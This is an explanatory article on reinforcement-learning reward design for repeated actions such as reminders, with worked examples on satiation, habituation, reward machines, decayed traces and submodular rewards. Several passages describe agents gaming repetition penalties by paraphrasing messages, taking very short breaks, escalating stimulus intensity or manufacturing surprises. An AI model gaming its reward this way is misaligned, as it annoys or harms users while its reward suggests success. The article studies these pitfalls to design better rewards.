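# How reward design should handle actions whose value falls or reverses with repetition

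## What happens to the value of a good action when it is repeated?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, that is higher for better results, and over many trials training shifts it towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Reward design is the job of choosing those numbers. It is fairly easy when an action is worth the same every time, but many useful actions become less helpful or even harmful when repeated. One reminder to take a pill helps, a second may catch someone who missed the first, and by the fifth the person has switched off notifications. Praise and searches of the same file also lose value with repetition. If every repetition earns the same reward, the agent learns to repeat the action too often.

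At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the information about the situation on which it bases its choice. It then picks an action. Its policy is the rule that connects the two: in this state, do that. After the action it receives a reward, which is a single number. Training does not maximise each reward separately. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

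return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

This sum doesn't make an action less attractive when it is repeated. Discounting depends on when a reward arrives, not on how many like it came before. If an action earns 5 each time, then apart from discounting, the thousandth 5 adds as much as the first. The designer has to build any decline with repetition into the reward.

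### Marginal and total value

Marginal value is the real benefit or harm that one more repetition adds. Total value is what all the repetitions have added together. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) call these marginal and total utility, as economists do, and illustrate them with an office worker who has a use for five paperclips. A sixth paperclip takes up space and costs money to make, so its marginal utility is negative. Textbook curves tend to stop around there because a sensible buyer would stop buying. Henry and colleagues extend the curve further down because a machine told to make paperclips might continue. They make the convenient but unmeasured assumption that marginal utility keeps falling in a straight line below zero.

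In a smaller example, an assistant sends a person reminders about one task, and after n earlier reminders the next one is worth 5 − 3n, in arbitrary units.

| Reminder | Earlier reminders (n) | Marginal value | Total value | Total reward at a flat 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 6 | 15 |
| Fourth | 3 | −4 | 2 | 20 |

The total peaks at 7 after two reminders, so two is the reversal point, the number beyond which one more does harm. The total stays positive through the fourth reminder, and a fifth would take it to −5. An audit of whether the reminders did more good than harm overall would therefore pass all four, even though the last two only did harm.

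A flat reward of 5 per reminder is an act-based reward, which the agent receives for performing the action, whatever follows. Four reminders bring a total reward of 20, but their real value is 2. Discounting does not fix this. With γ = 0.9 and one reminder per step, the flat reward gives a return of 9.5 for two reminders and about 17.2 for four, so the agent still prefers four. If it sends reminders forever, its return approaches 50, while the real values, under the same formula and discounting, sum to −220.

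Suppose instead that the reward equals the marginal value. Rewards of 5, 2, −1 and −4 add up to the true total after each reminder, and an agent that maximises their sum stops after two. But the agent can only learn this if its state includes the number of reminders it has sent. Henry and colleagues likewise say that, for any repeatable behaviour, the choice to do it again should depend on how many times the agent has done it recently. The count should cover only recent reminders because the formula 5 − 3n doesn't account for time. Taken literally, it would limit the assistant to two reminders ever.

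### Four reasons why value falls

The same decline in value can have quite different causes. For a reward designer, the most important differences are whether the value stops at zero or becomes negative, and whether it recovers after a rest.

Satiation is the fall in an action's value because the action has already met the need it serves. In the pure case the value stops at zero: someone who remembers the appointment gains nothing from hearing about it again. It goes negative only where the surplus has a cost of its own, as with the paperclips. A rest restores the value to the extent that the need returns. Henry and colleagues give the example of pizza, where each slice lowers the value of the next, but slices two hours apart keep more of their value because hunger comes back in between. They also cite an analysis of golf demand by Hartmann, in which a recent round lowered the marginal utility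 of another and the effect wore off after a certain period. Waiting does nothing by itself, though. If the person has finished the task, a month without reminders won't make the next one useful. (Rewards that track needs with target levels build on this idea.)

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus is repeated. Someone may stop noticing the buzz of a pill reminder even though they still need to take the pill. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) assumes in its mathematics that a response can't fall below zero. So if a reminder works only through the person's response, its value can't fall below zero either, and rest restores at least some of it. Habituation also isn't necessarily a malfunction. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes how *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets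 when something touches them, reopens them during rain although the drops keep hitting it. The plant can't photosynthesise properly while its leaflets are folded, and a harmless stimulus isn't a good enough reason to keep them that way.

Accumulating harm differs in that it can make an action's value negative, because each use adds a little to the damage left by earlier ones. Henry and colleagues model this with the opponent process theory of the psychologists Solomon and Corbit, in which a pleasant experience sets off a short good feeling followed by a weaker, longer bad one. The bad feeling fades if there is enough time before the next experience, but when experiences are too close together, the bad feelings build up and lower the person's baseline mood. In their simulation, the drop in mood levelled off during rapid repetition, and mood returned to its baseline after the behaviour stopped.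 The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce a reversal, but it isn't evidence that reminders, for example, work this way.

As evidence from people, Henry and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 observational studies of coffee and depression, which found a lower risk at up to 600 mL a day and a higher risk above that. Heavy coffee drinkers may differ from moderate ones in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Pausing a repeated action helps only if the harm it has done is temporary. Irritation at an app's reminders fades in a day or two, but a pause won't bring back someone who has already deleted the app.

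Finally, a repetition may yield nothing new. A second search of an unchanged file for the same phrase returns the same lines. Its value drops to zero at once rather than gradually, or slightly below zero if the time and computing it uses are counted. The value returns only when the file changes, however long the agent waits. A reward that recovered over time would encourage the agent to rerun the search periodically for no reason.

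In practice, these causes occur together. Habituation alone cannot explain the reminder example, because its values fall below zero, so the repeated reminders must also impose some burden or harm. The terms overlap too. A reinforcer is a stimulus that makes the behaviour producing it more frequent, and *Reward Satiation*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines satiation as a change in a reinforcer's incentive value as someone consumes or experiences it, which is broad enough to include habituation. McSweeney (2004), in *Dynamic changes in reinforcer effectiveness*, criticises early researchers for labelling the loss of effectiveness satiation without running the experiments needed to confirm it. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reviews evidence that habituation to a particular food, as well as reduced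 need, contributes to the loss of interest in it after a meal.

To distinguish habituation from satiation, *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) recommends changing the stimulus, or interrupting with an unrelated one, once responding has declined. If responding then picks up although the animal is as full as before, satiation can't fully explain the decline. Lloyd and colleagues also studied animals that worked only to make a light come on. Responding fell within the session, and bodily satiation could not explain it because the animals consumed nothing. The same test works for reminders. If a person reacts to a new sound or wording, they had habituated to the old one. If they don't react, the task may be done.

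The evidence on praise is harder to interpret. Lloyd and colleagues describe a review in which people praised before a task improved less in response to social reinforcers than people who had not been praised. Their need for approval may have been sated, or they may have habituated to hearing praise, and the studies' designs cannot separate these explanations. Murphy, McSweeney and colleagues (2003), in a paper also titled *Dynamic changes in reinforcer effectiveness*, note that nobody had worked out what satiation for praise or attention looks like.

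### The features of habituation

Of the four causes, habituation has been described in the most detail. In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of it, which Davis and Egger describe one by one in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*. After a meeting of researchers in August 2007, *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) revised the list, substantially changing only a few entries and adding a tenth. According to Smart and colleagues, only two of the ten are necessary for habituation: the response declines with repetition, and it recovers when the stimulus stops. The other eight hold for only some habituating systems, so a designer should check the data for them.

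The decline usually follows a negative exponential curve, steep at first and then flatter, as Davis and Egger report. If each reminder is worth half as much as the one before, the first four might be worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. Every further reminder still adds something and the total approaches 10, so there is no reversal point. An agent whose reward depends only on the person's response therefore never has a reason to stop. Subtracting 1 for each interruption changes the values to 4, 1.5, 0.25 and −0.375, so the agent stops after three reminders.

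Spontaneous recovery means that the response comes back, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus. A reward that falls with the lifetime count of an action doesn't allow for this recovery. Smart and colleagues find the same problem in a minimal model, where a receptivity that shrinks with time reproduces the decline but keeps shrinking whether or not the stimulus continues. They fix it by making receptivity depend on a fading memory of recent stimuli, which is close to what a decayed trace does for an agent. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline tends to become faster, so a reward that restarts the original curve after each rest may eventually be too generous.

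Responses decline faster or further when stimuli come closer together, which suggests a reward that falls more steeply when actions are closely spaced. The revised list also includes faster recovery after frequent stimulation. But Davis and Egger describe work by Davis on the startle response in which longer intervals between stimuli reduced the decline during training and left a larger one afterwards, when all animals were tested at the same interval. A team that measures clicks only while a campaign is running would miss the later drop.

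Lloyd and colleagues report that animals working for strong reinforcers such as food or water respond more when reinforcement comes more often, while animals working for the onset of a light can respond less. They suspect that the difference comes from the rate of habituation, which is fastest for weak sensory events. Most of what an assistant can offer a person, such as a chime, a smile or a word of approval, is presumably more like the light than the food, though nobody in these sources tests that.

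A weak stimulus loses its effect faster than a strong one, and a very strong one may show no noticeable decline. The reward should therefore not apply the same rate of decline to a quiet badge on an icon and a loud alarm. If the reward depends on getting a response, the agent can increase its reward by using more intense stimuli, so the design needs a separate penalty for intensity. As with frequency, the effect of intensity depends on when it is measured. When all the animals later heard the same tone, those that had previously heard strong tones showed the greater drop in response.

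Further stimulation after the response has bottomed out still slows recovery. A reminder that nobody reacts to therefore delays the day when reminders will work again, even though the response is zero both before and after it. The reward for such a reminder should be negative, and the agent's count should keep rising even when the measured response can't fall any further.

Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus. Thompson and Spencer's version stressed that it spreads to similar stimuli, while the revised version stresses that it does not spread to everything. A single repetition count for all messages would penalize a first warning about a gas leak because of ten earlier reminders about laundry. Completely separate counts would let the agent avoid the penalty by changing a word. Similar actions therefore need to add partly to each other's counts.

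Dishabituation is the return of a habituated response after a different, usually strong, stimulus. Davis and Egger describe a cat that has stopped turning towards a bell, sees a mouse run past, and then turns towards the bell again. The bell's effect depends on other events as well as its own history, so a reward computed only from an action's own history will sometimes be too low. The opposite mistake is to let the agent create surprises to revive interest. This works less well each time, because dishabituation also weakens with repetition.

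Rankin and colleagues added one feature, long-term habituation, in which some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks. An assistant that clears its count of repetitions at the end of every conversation would miss these lasting effects.

### Benefit to a person and reward to an agent

Repeating an action can reduce its benefit to a person, the agent's reward signal (the number that training uses), or both. Under the flat reward, the benefit of a reminder drops from 5 to −4 while the reward signal stays at 5.

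A signal can also decline with repetition even if nobody's welfare does. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation* uses models of a synapse that passes on less and less of a repeated stimulus and recovers when the stimulus is absent, with constants that set how fast each of these happens. This decline is engineered into the robot to help pick out what is new.

In the experiments that Lloyd and colleagues discuss, the animal that learns to work for a light also habituates to it, and the light gradually stops being worth working for. When a person uses the assistant, it is the person who habituates while the assistant learns, so the person's fatigue has no effect on the assistant's behaviour until someone measures or estimates it and includes it in the reward.

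A designer will often want the reward for a repeated action to follow the action's benefit. If the reward falls too slowly, the agent nags, and if it falls too fast, the agent abandons things that still matter. For example, a daily insulin reminder meets a need that returns every day, and a reward that faded with each day's use would teach the assistant to drop the reminder.

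## How can an agent keep track of what it has done recently?

In the reminder example, an assistant whose reward equals the marginal value stops after two reminders, but only if it knows that it has sent two. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume such knowledge because they assume the Markov property, which holds when the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard comes close to having this property, but it doesn't show whether the same position has already occurred twice, and a third occurrence lets a player claim a draw.

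A reward of 5 − 3n breaks the Markov property if the state leaves out n. The same reminder can then earn 5 one time and −1 another in what looks like the same situation. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied rewards that depend on history in *Rewarding Behaviors*. In one of their examples, an agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, but the situation after the delivery can look the same either way.

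Standard methods can't handle this because they work out the value of each state from the states that can follow it:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

If the reward depends on the history, the expected return from a state s depends on how the agent got there, so no single value V(s) is correct. An agent could treat every possible history as a separate state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Bacchus and colleagues instead attach a label to each state that summarizes the relevant part of the history. They prove that the best policy for the problem with labeled states is also the best policy for the original one.

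In their method, the designer writes the reward as logical formulas about the past, and an algorithm builds the labels. One formula, a simple repetition rule, rewards reaching a goal at most once every k steps. The amount of memory needed depends on the formula. Rewarding only the first success takes one bit, to record whether it has happened. If the reward depends on whether something was true exactly n steps ago, the agent has to remember every step in between, which takes 2ⁿ labels, or 1,024 for n = 10.

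A short summary can be as good as the full history if it holds the right information. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for what it calls ideal agent state dynamics. In one of its examples, an agent balancing a pole on a cart sees only velocities but knows the starting positions, so it can work out the current positions by adding up the velocities. An assistant that keeps a count of the reminders it has sent is doing much the same.

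### What goes wrong when the count is hidden

Suppose the assistant has four chances to send a reminder but can't see how many it has already sent or what time it is. Every chance looks the same to it, so it can only choose a probability p of sending each time. Its expected total value is 20p − 18p², which peaks at about 5.6 when p is 5/9. An assistant that can see the count gets 7 every time. With p at 5/9, the first assistant sends nothing about 4% of the time and all four reminders nearly 10% of the time. If it isn't allowed to choose at random, its best option is to send all four, for a total of 2.

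A hidden history also makes learning harder, because the rewards look random. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested this on a small grid with letters on some squares. The agent had to visit the letters in a fixed order while a separate program, the monitor, tracked its progress and determined the reward. Moving onto C from the same square was correct after A and B but meant failure otherwise. Over 1,000 training episodes, agents that could see the monitor's state learned the task, while agents that couldn't see it never did so reliably. Some successful agents also earned extra rewards for intermediate stages, but others succeeded without them, so the extra rewards don't explain the difference. The task tests order rather than repetition, but a hidden count makes rewards look random in the same way.

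McCallum describes an earlier algorithm by Whitehead that handles hidden state by avoiding it. When a state gives inconsistent rewards, the algorithm sets that state's value so low that the agent never returns to it. An assistant built this way might stop sending reminders, including the useful first one.

An agent's memory of its observations won't help if the reward depends on its past actions. *The act of remembering* (2020) illustrates this with a task that gives a reward of 1 for taking three particular actions in the right order and 0 for anything else. Even a memory that includes actions can hold too little. In one such case, Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated return for each action in each state, switched back and forth between a perfect policy and one that got no reward, because the memory could look the same after a correct start and an incorrect one.

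Hidden history isn't always a serious problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), agents earned extra reward for simple sequences of actions, so their reward depended on past actions that they couldn't see. Adding a summary of those actions to the state made only minor differences in three tasks. Presumably an agent can produce a simple sequence by always reacting to a situation in the same way. But to limit repetition, it has to choose differently in a situation that looks the same.

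### Reward machines

A reward machine is a more recent way to give an agent the history it needs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of stages (which they call states) with rules for which events move the machine between stages and what reward the agent gets. In their coffee example, the machine starts in a stage that gives no reward. When the agent picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second stage, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office. The agent sees the machine's stage along with the ordinary state, and the two together have the Markov property even when the ordinary state alone doesn't.

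A reward machine for reminders could have four stages, for zero, one, two, and three or more reminders sent. Sending another would earn 5, 2, −1 or −4, depending on the stage, and move the machine to the next stage until it reached the last. A new task would return it to the first. The fifth reminder would earn −4, the same as the fourth, whereas the formula 5 − 3n would give −7. They differ because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a reward machine can't count without limit. This hardly matters for reminders, since the agent should stop after the second.

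One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' methods also lets the agent learn about stages it hasn't reached. After each action, the method computes what the same action would have earned in every other stage, and trains the agent on all of these cases. The assistant could then learn, without sending anyone four reminders, that a fourth earns −4. But the method assumes that the environment responds the same way whatever stage the machine is in. People respond differently to a fourth reminder than to a first, so the method could predict their reactions wrongly even if it computed the rewards correctly.

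Several extensions relax the limits of reward machines. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, which can keep an unlimited count, but its rules can test only whether a counter is zero. Donnelly and colleagues point out that comparing a count with a threshold M therefore takes M counters or M separate stages. Their system stores the count as a number and compares it with M directly, so the rule doesn't get longer as the threshold rises. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, but a limit on repetition rarely needs one.

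Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards, while the real benefit of a second reminder varies. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards. A designer may not know which past events matter. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, infer from data which events change later rewards and build the machine from those.

### Four ways to track repetition

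Many repetition rules need much less machinery than this. A single number may be enough, and there are four obvious candidates:

- A total count goes up by 1 with every use and never comes down.
- A window count includes only uses in the last k steps.
- The time since last use, τ, is 1 on the step after a use and grows by 1 with each further step of rest.
- A decayed trace z follows z(t+1) = λz(t) + a(t), where a(t) is 1 if the agent takes the action at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the trace that survives each step.

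Suppose an agent acts twice, rests twice and then acts once more. Let the value of a use be 5 − 3 × tracker, with a window of two steps and λ = 0.5. The time since last use, τ, rises with rest, so this formula would make the value fall as the agent rests. The column for τ therefore uses 5 − 3 × 0.5^(τ−1). The table shows the value of a use at each step, or the value it would have on the steps when the agent rests.

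| Step | Agent | Total count | Two-step window | Time since last use | Decayed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | acts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | rests | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | rests | −1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| 5 | acts | −1 | 5 | 4.25 | 3.875 |

The trace starts at 0, rises to 1 and then 1.5 after the two uses, and falls to 0.75 and then 0.375 during the rest. The last action is therefore worth 5 − 3 × 0.375 = 3.875. The same action is harmful under the total count, at −1, and has its full value of 5 under the window. Which value is right depends on how the real effect wears off.

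A total count fits effects that never wear off. It also fits searches of a file if the count restarts whenever the file changes.

A window count fits a limit that lifts all at once, such as a maximum number of doses of a medicine in 24 hours. However, the count alone doesn't provide enough information to update it. If a two-step window holds one use, that use will still count at the next step if it happened one step ago, but not if it happened two steps ago. To keep the Markov property with a window of k steps, the state has to record which of those steps contained a use, and there are 2ᵏ possible patterns.

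The time since last use works well when a single use fully resets an action's value. For example, the value of checking a mailbox depends on how much mail may have arrived since the last check, regardless of how many checks came before. Irritation, however, also depends on how many times the action has been repeated. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, point out that the time since last use can't distinguish two uses in a row from ten. Under the formula in the table, an assistant that sent a reminder at every step would receive a reward of 2 for each one forever. Their alternative counts upwards during rest and downwards during a run of uses, so ten in a row give −10. But one step of rest sets the count back to 1 however long the run was, and an agent could exploit that by taking very short breaks.

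A decayed trace suits effects that build up with use and wear off quickly at first, then more slowly. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, apart from scaling and random noise, to model a listener who tires of a song and then recovers. The next value of the trace depends only on its current value and the action, so the agent doesn't have to store the times of past uses.

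The choice of λ matters a lot. With λ = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the last action in the example is worth only 0.38. Ideally, λ should come from data on how quickly people recover. If half the effect wears off in a day and each step is an hour, λ is 0.5^(1/24), or about 0.97. λ also limits the trace, which approaches 1/(1 − λ) under constant use. For λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so the value in the example can never fall below −1, even after a hundred reminders in a row. If long runs do more harm than that, the designer needs to use a steeper slope or a larger λ. Some habituation lasts for weeks and some fades in minutes, so a designer may need one slow trace and one fast one to represent both.

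Falling rewards also change how an agent can evaluate a policy. A common shortcut is to estimate how often the policy will visit each state, with later visits counting for less (the successor representation), and multiply that by the state's reward. This overestimates the total reward from a state whose reward shrinks with every visit. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) replaces the successor representation with one that accounts for the shrinking.

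### What counts as the same action?

All four trackers need a rule for deciding when an action is a repetition. In a reward machine, the labelling function provides this rule by translating what has just happened into the events that change the machine's state. Donnelly and colleagues' event patterns can specify some details and leave others open. For example, a pattern could match any reminder about a particular pill, whatever its wording.

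If a rule counts only messages with the exact same wording as repeats, the agent learns to paraphrase, but a rule that lumps all messages together brings back the problem of the laundry reminders and the gas leak warning. The best rule depends on why the value falls. If a reminder loses value because it has met a need, all reminders that serve that need should count together, however they are worded. If the person has stopped noticing a chime, every message with that chime should count, whatever it is about. For a search that returns nothing new, the rule should take into account which file the agent searched, what it searched for, and whether the file has changed since.

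It makes more sense to compare tool calls by what they could return than by how they are written. Searches for "parse_date" and "parseDate" look almost identical but may find different lines of code, while two different commands can print the same unchanged file.

Actions can also count partly towards each other. For action i, the trace becomes

zᵢ(t+1) = λzᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ(t)

where aⱼ(t) is 1 if the agent takes action j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is the amount that action j adds to the tracker for action i. An exact repetition has a weight of 1 and an unrelated action has a weight of 0. Small weights still add up. If each laundry reminder adds 0.1 to the tracker for gas warnings and nothing decays, ten of them lower the value of a gas warning from 5 to 2. For urgent warnings a weight of 0 is probably safer.

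### Whose repetitions count?

An assistant may hold many conversations with one person, and many copies of the same model may be running at once. If the tracker covers only one conversation, a person could receive one reminder in each of ten conversations, and each would be counted as the first. If the tracker covers every user, the reward would penalise the first reminder to a new person because thousands of others had already received one.

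It is reasonable to keep a record of recent actions wherever their effect builds up. The effect of reminders builds up in the person receiving them, so the record should span conversations and ideally different apps. One dental app keeps track of its recent prompts. The effect of website requests builds up at the server, which a thousand agents sending one request each can overload as easily as one agent sending a thousand. The agents therefore need a shared record, or the server has to report its load to them. But somebody has to store a shared record, and a log of everything an assistant has said to a person is sensitive information.

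This choice also affects training. If every training episode starts a new conversation with the tracker at 0, the agent never practises with someone who has already had three reminders that day. Starting some episodes with the tracker above 0 would give it that practice, as long as the simulated person or the reward also reflects the earlier reminders.

### Would rewarding outcomes make a repetition rule unnecessary?

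So far, the reward has been act-based, with a correction for repetition. An outcome-based reward is given for the person's resulting condition, such as each day they take their pill, and the reminders themselves add nothing to it. If too many reminders make the person switch off notifications, they miss pills later and the return falls, so an agent that plans ahead will limit its reminders. Nobody has to guess a formula such as 5 − 3n, and the agent can find a different reversal point for each person. It also gains nothing by paraphrasing a reminder unless the new wording helps.

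This argument is sound if the reward measures everything that matters, the agent gives enough weight to the future, and its state contains the relevant history. A repetition penalty would then be counterproductive because it would penalize the same harm twice. In practice, these conditions often fail.

The harm may come late. Suppose one more reminder earns a reward of 1 now and a penalty of 3 after 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is discounted to about 0.36, so the agent sends the reminder. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is discounted to about 2.5, so the agent does not send it. No discount factor helps if the harm falls outside the training episode. If the episode is a single conversation, a person deleting the app the following week does not affect the return.

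The harm may also go unmeasured. Leqi and colleagues note that recommender systems rarely observe what people prefer, and learn from purchases, ratings or clicks instead. These records are also skewed, for instance because people with strong opinions write more reviews. Someone who takes the pill every day but has come to dread the reminders counts as a complete success if the reward only measures pills taken.

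An agent rewarded for outcomes still needs to track repetition. In Leqi and colleagues' model, the reward is the person's own enjoyment, but the enjoyment a song will bring depends on how often and how recently the person has heard it, so the agent needs that history to choose well. It could ignore the history only if it could observe the person's boredom or irritation directly. Planning can also be hard, even when the agent knows exactly how each action's value falls and recovers. Laforgue and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule in their model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

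An agent that learns only from outcomes also has to do some harm before it can learn to avoid doing it. If the harm is rare or delayed, the agent may have to annoy a lot of people before it learns the pattern. A repetition rule lets the designer give the agent what is already known about the harm.

For many applications, the best choice is probably to reward outcomes, include a tracker in the state, and penalize repetition only for harm that the measured outcome doesn't include. For example, if each earlier reminder lowers the value of the next by 3 points and the measured outcome already reflects 2 of them, the penalty should be 1 point per earlier reminder. A penalty of 3 would count those 2 points twice and make the assistant stop sending reminders too soon.

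## How should the reward fall as repetitions mount?

Once an agent can see how often it has recently repeated an action, the designer must choose how the reward falls with each repetition. The reward can fall in a straight line, as in 5 − 3n, shrink towards zero without reaching it, or reach zero and stay there. The table shows the total reward an assistant would collect for the same reminders under each option.

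| Reminders sent | Halving (5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625) | Floor at zero (5, 2, 0, 0) | Straight line (5, 2, −1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 7 | 2 |

In this example the straight line matches the real value. The totals are close for the first two reminders, so a trial that stopped there would give little evidence of which curve is right. From the third reminder on, halving always gives the assistant a small gain for sending another. With a floor at zero it neither gains nor loses, so it stops or continues by chance. Only the straight line lowers its total with each further reminder.

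### A reward that shrinks with every visit

In Moskovitz and colleagues' model, as with halving, each visit to a state multiplies its reward by a constant factor λ between 0 and 1. After n visits, the reward for state s is λⁿr(s), where r(s) is its original reward. This λ applies once per visit, unlike the λ of a decayed trace, which applies once per time step. A designer can apply the model to reminders by treating each reminder as a visit.

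The usual way to calculate what a policy will earn overestimates the return when rewards shrink with repetition. It multiplies the reward in each state by the successor representation M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. For an assistant that sends a reminder at every step, with γ = 0.9, that number is 10, so a reward of 5 per reminder gives a return of 50. But if the reward halves each time, the true return is 5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 9.1, so the estimate is more than five times too high.

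The replacement, which Moskovitz and colleagues call the λ representation, follows two rules:

- If s is not s′, then Φ(s, s′) = γ × (expected Φ from the next state to s′).
- If s is s′, then Φ(s, s) = 1 + λγ × (expected Φ from the next state back to s).

The extra λ in the second rule works because each visit reduces every later reward from that state by the same factor, so one multiplication accounts for all of them. If the agent has already visited s′ n times, it multiplies the result by λⁿr(s′). It can therefore evaluate a fixed policy with one table instead of learning a separate value for each possible count. The table is the ordinary successor representation when λ = 1. If λ = 0, only the first visit earns a reward, which suits searches of an unchanged file.

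Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and found that the estimates were accurate when the representation used the true factor. They also applied it to foraging, in which an animal depletes a patch of food as it eats and must decide when to move on.

A shrinking reward works well for deciding when to switch tasks. A foraging animal leaves a patch when another offers more, even if the first patch hasn't become harmful. Similarly, an assistant with another task that earns a reward of 1 per step switches after the third reminder, since a fourth would earn only 0.625. If it has nothing else to do, it keeps sending reminders forever. The number of reminders a person receives would then depend on how busy the assistant is, not on how many the person can stand. A fixed penalty for each reminder would make the assistant stop, but the stopping point would then come from the penalty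 rather than the shrinking reward.

Multiplying by a factor also goes wrong when the original reward is negative. If the first insult loses 5 points and the factor is 0.5, the fifth loses only 0.31. The factor should therefore apply only to an action's benefit, with a separate term for its harm.

In this basic form, the reward does not recover with rest, because the reduction depends only on the number of visits. To let it recover, a designer can replace n with a decayed trace z. With z at 0.375, as it was after two uses and two steps of rest, the reward for a reminder would be 5 × 0.5^0.375, or about 3.9. However, the single table no longer works, because the factor now changes with time as well as with visits.

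### Paying for what each action adds

Two actions can overlap without being the same. If a drone photographs ten hectares of forest and then ten more, of which six were in the first picture, the second picture adds only four. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving a value F(A) to the whole set A of things the agent has visited. F is submodular if

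F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

whenever B contains everything in A and v is in neither. Each side is a marginal gain, the amount that adding v contributes. The condition means that v never contributes more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it.

A set can't contain the same thing twice, so Prajapat and colleagues label each visit with its time step. A designer can ignore the labels, so that repeat visits add nothing, or use them to make each repeat worth less. In one of their tasks, the agent collects fruit from a grid and should pick a certain number of each kind. Its total reward is the sum over kinds of min(number picked, number wanted), so extra fruit of any kind adds nothing.

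A submodular total can decline. F is monotone if adding something never lowers its value. The real total for the reminders goes 0, 5, 7, 6, 2. It is submodular because the gains keep falling, but it isn't monotone because the total drops after the second reminder. The totals under halving and under a floor at zero are both submodular and monotone.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, unless a common assumption in complexity theory is false, no algorithm with a manageable (polynomial) running time can always find a policy that earns a fixed fraction of the best submodular total, such as half or a tenth. The factor by which such algorithms unavoidably fall short can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the best total, even when nothing happens by chance. Their proof starts from the submodular orienteering problem, which asks for the most valuable path of limited length through a network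 of overlapping sites.

This hardness result concerns the worst case, and the difficulty comes from combining routes with overlaps. For one repeated reminder with a known value curve, the best policy is simply to stop when the next reminder would have negative value. The result is therefore no reason to avoid a falling reward for a simple repeated action.

Prajapat and colleagues train agents with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely when good results follow them. A simple version credits every action with the total for the whole episode. That is noisy, because a fourth useless search gets as much credit as the first useful one. Their method, SubPO, instead pays the marginal gain at each step:

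reward for visiting s = F(everything visited so far and s) − F(everything visited so far)

These gains add up to the total for the episode, apart from the value of the starting state. The update to the policy's parameters then follows

expected sum over steps i of ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) × (gains after action i − baseline)

The term ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the change in parameters that makes action aᵢ more likely. Subtracting the baseline, which can be a prediction of the later gains, reduces the noise. Each action gets credit for all the gains that come after it, even though Prajapat and colleagues call the method greedy. An agent can therefore learn to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

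SubPO sets the reward for each action equal to its marginal value, so the successive reminders receive rewards of 5, 2, −1 and −4. Prajapat and colleagues prove the update formula for any set function, including one whose total declines, so a designer can train the reminder assistant this way.

### Do the guarantees cover totals that decline?

The guarantees on the trained policy's quality are narrower, and all of them assume a monotone total. In one setting, the policy depends only on the time step, and each action takes the agent from any state to that action's own particular state with the same high probability. There, one algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total, and any point where ordinary gradient training settles achieves at least half of the best total.

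The other guarantee covers more general problems but depends on the curvature c, which measures how far gains can fall:

c = 1 − the smallest value of (gain from an item after others) / (gain from that item alone)

SubPO then achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best total, provided that the policy stores its choices in a table and c is strictly between 0 and 1. If the gain halves with each reminder and there are at most four reminders, the last gain is an eighth of the first, so the guarantee is 12.5%. With at most ten reminders, it is 0.2%. If a repeat is worth nothing, as with surplus bananas, c is 1 and there is no guarantee. For the real reminder values, the ratio for the fourth reminder is −4/5, so c is 1.8, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

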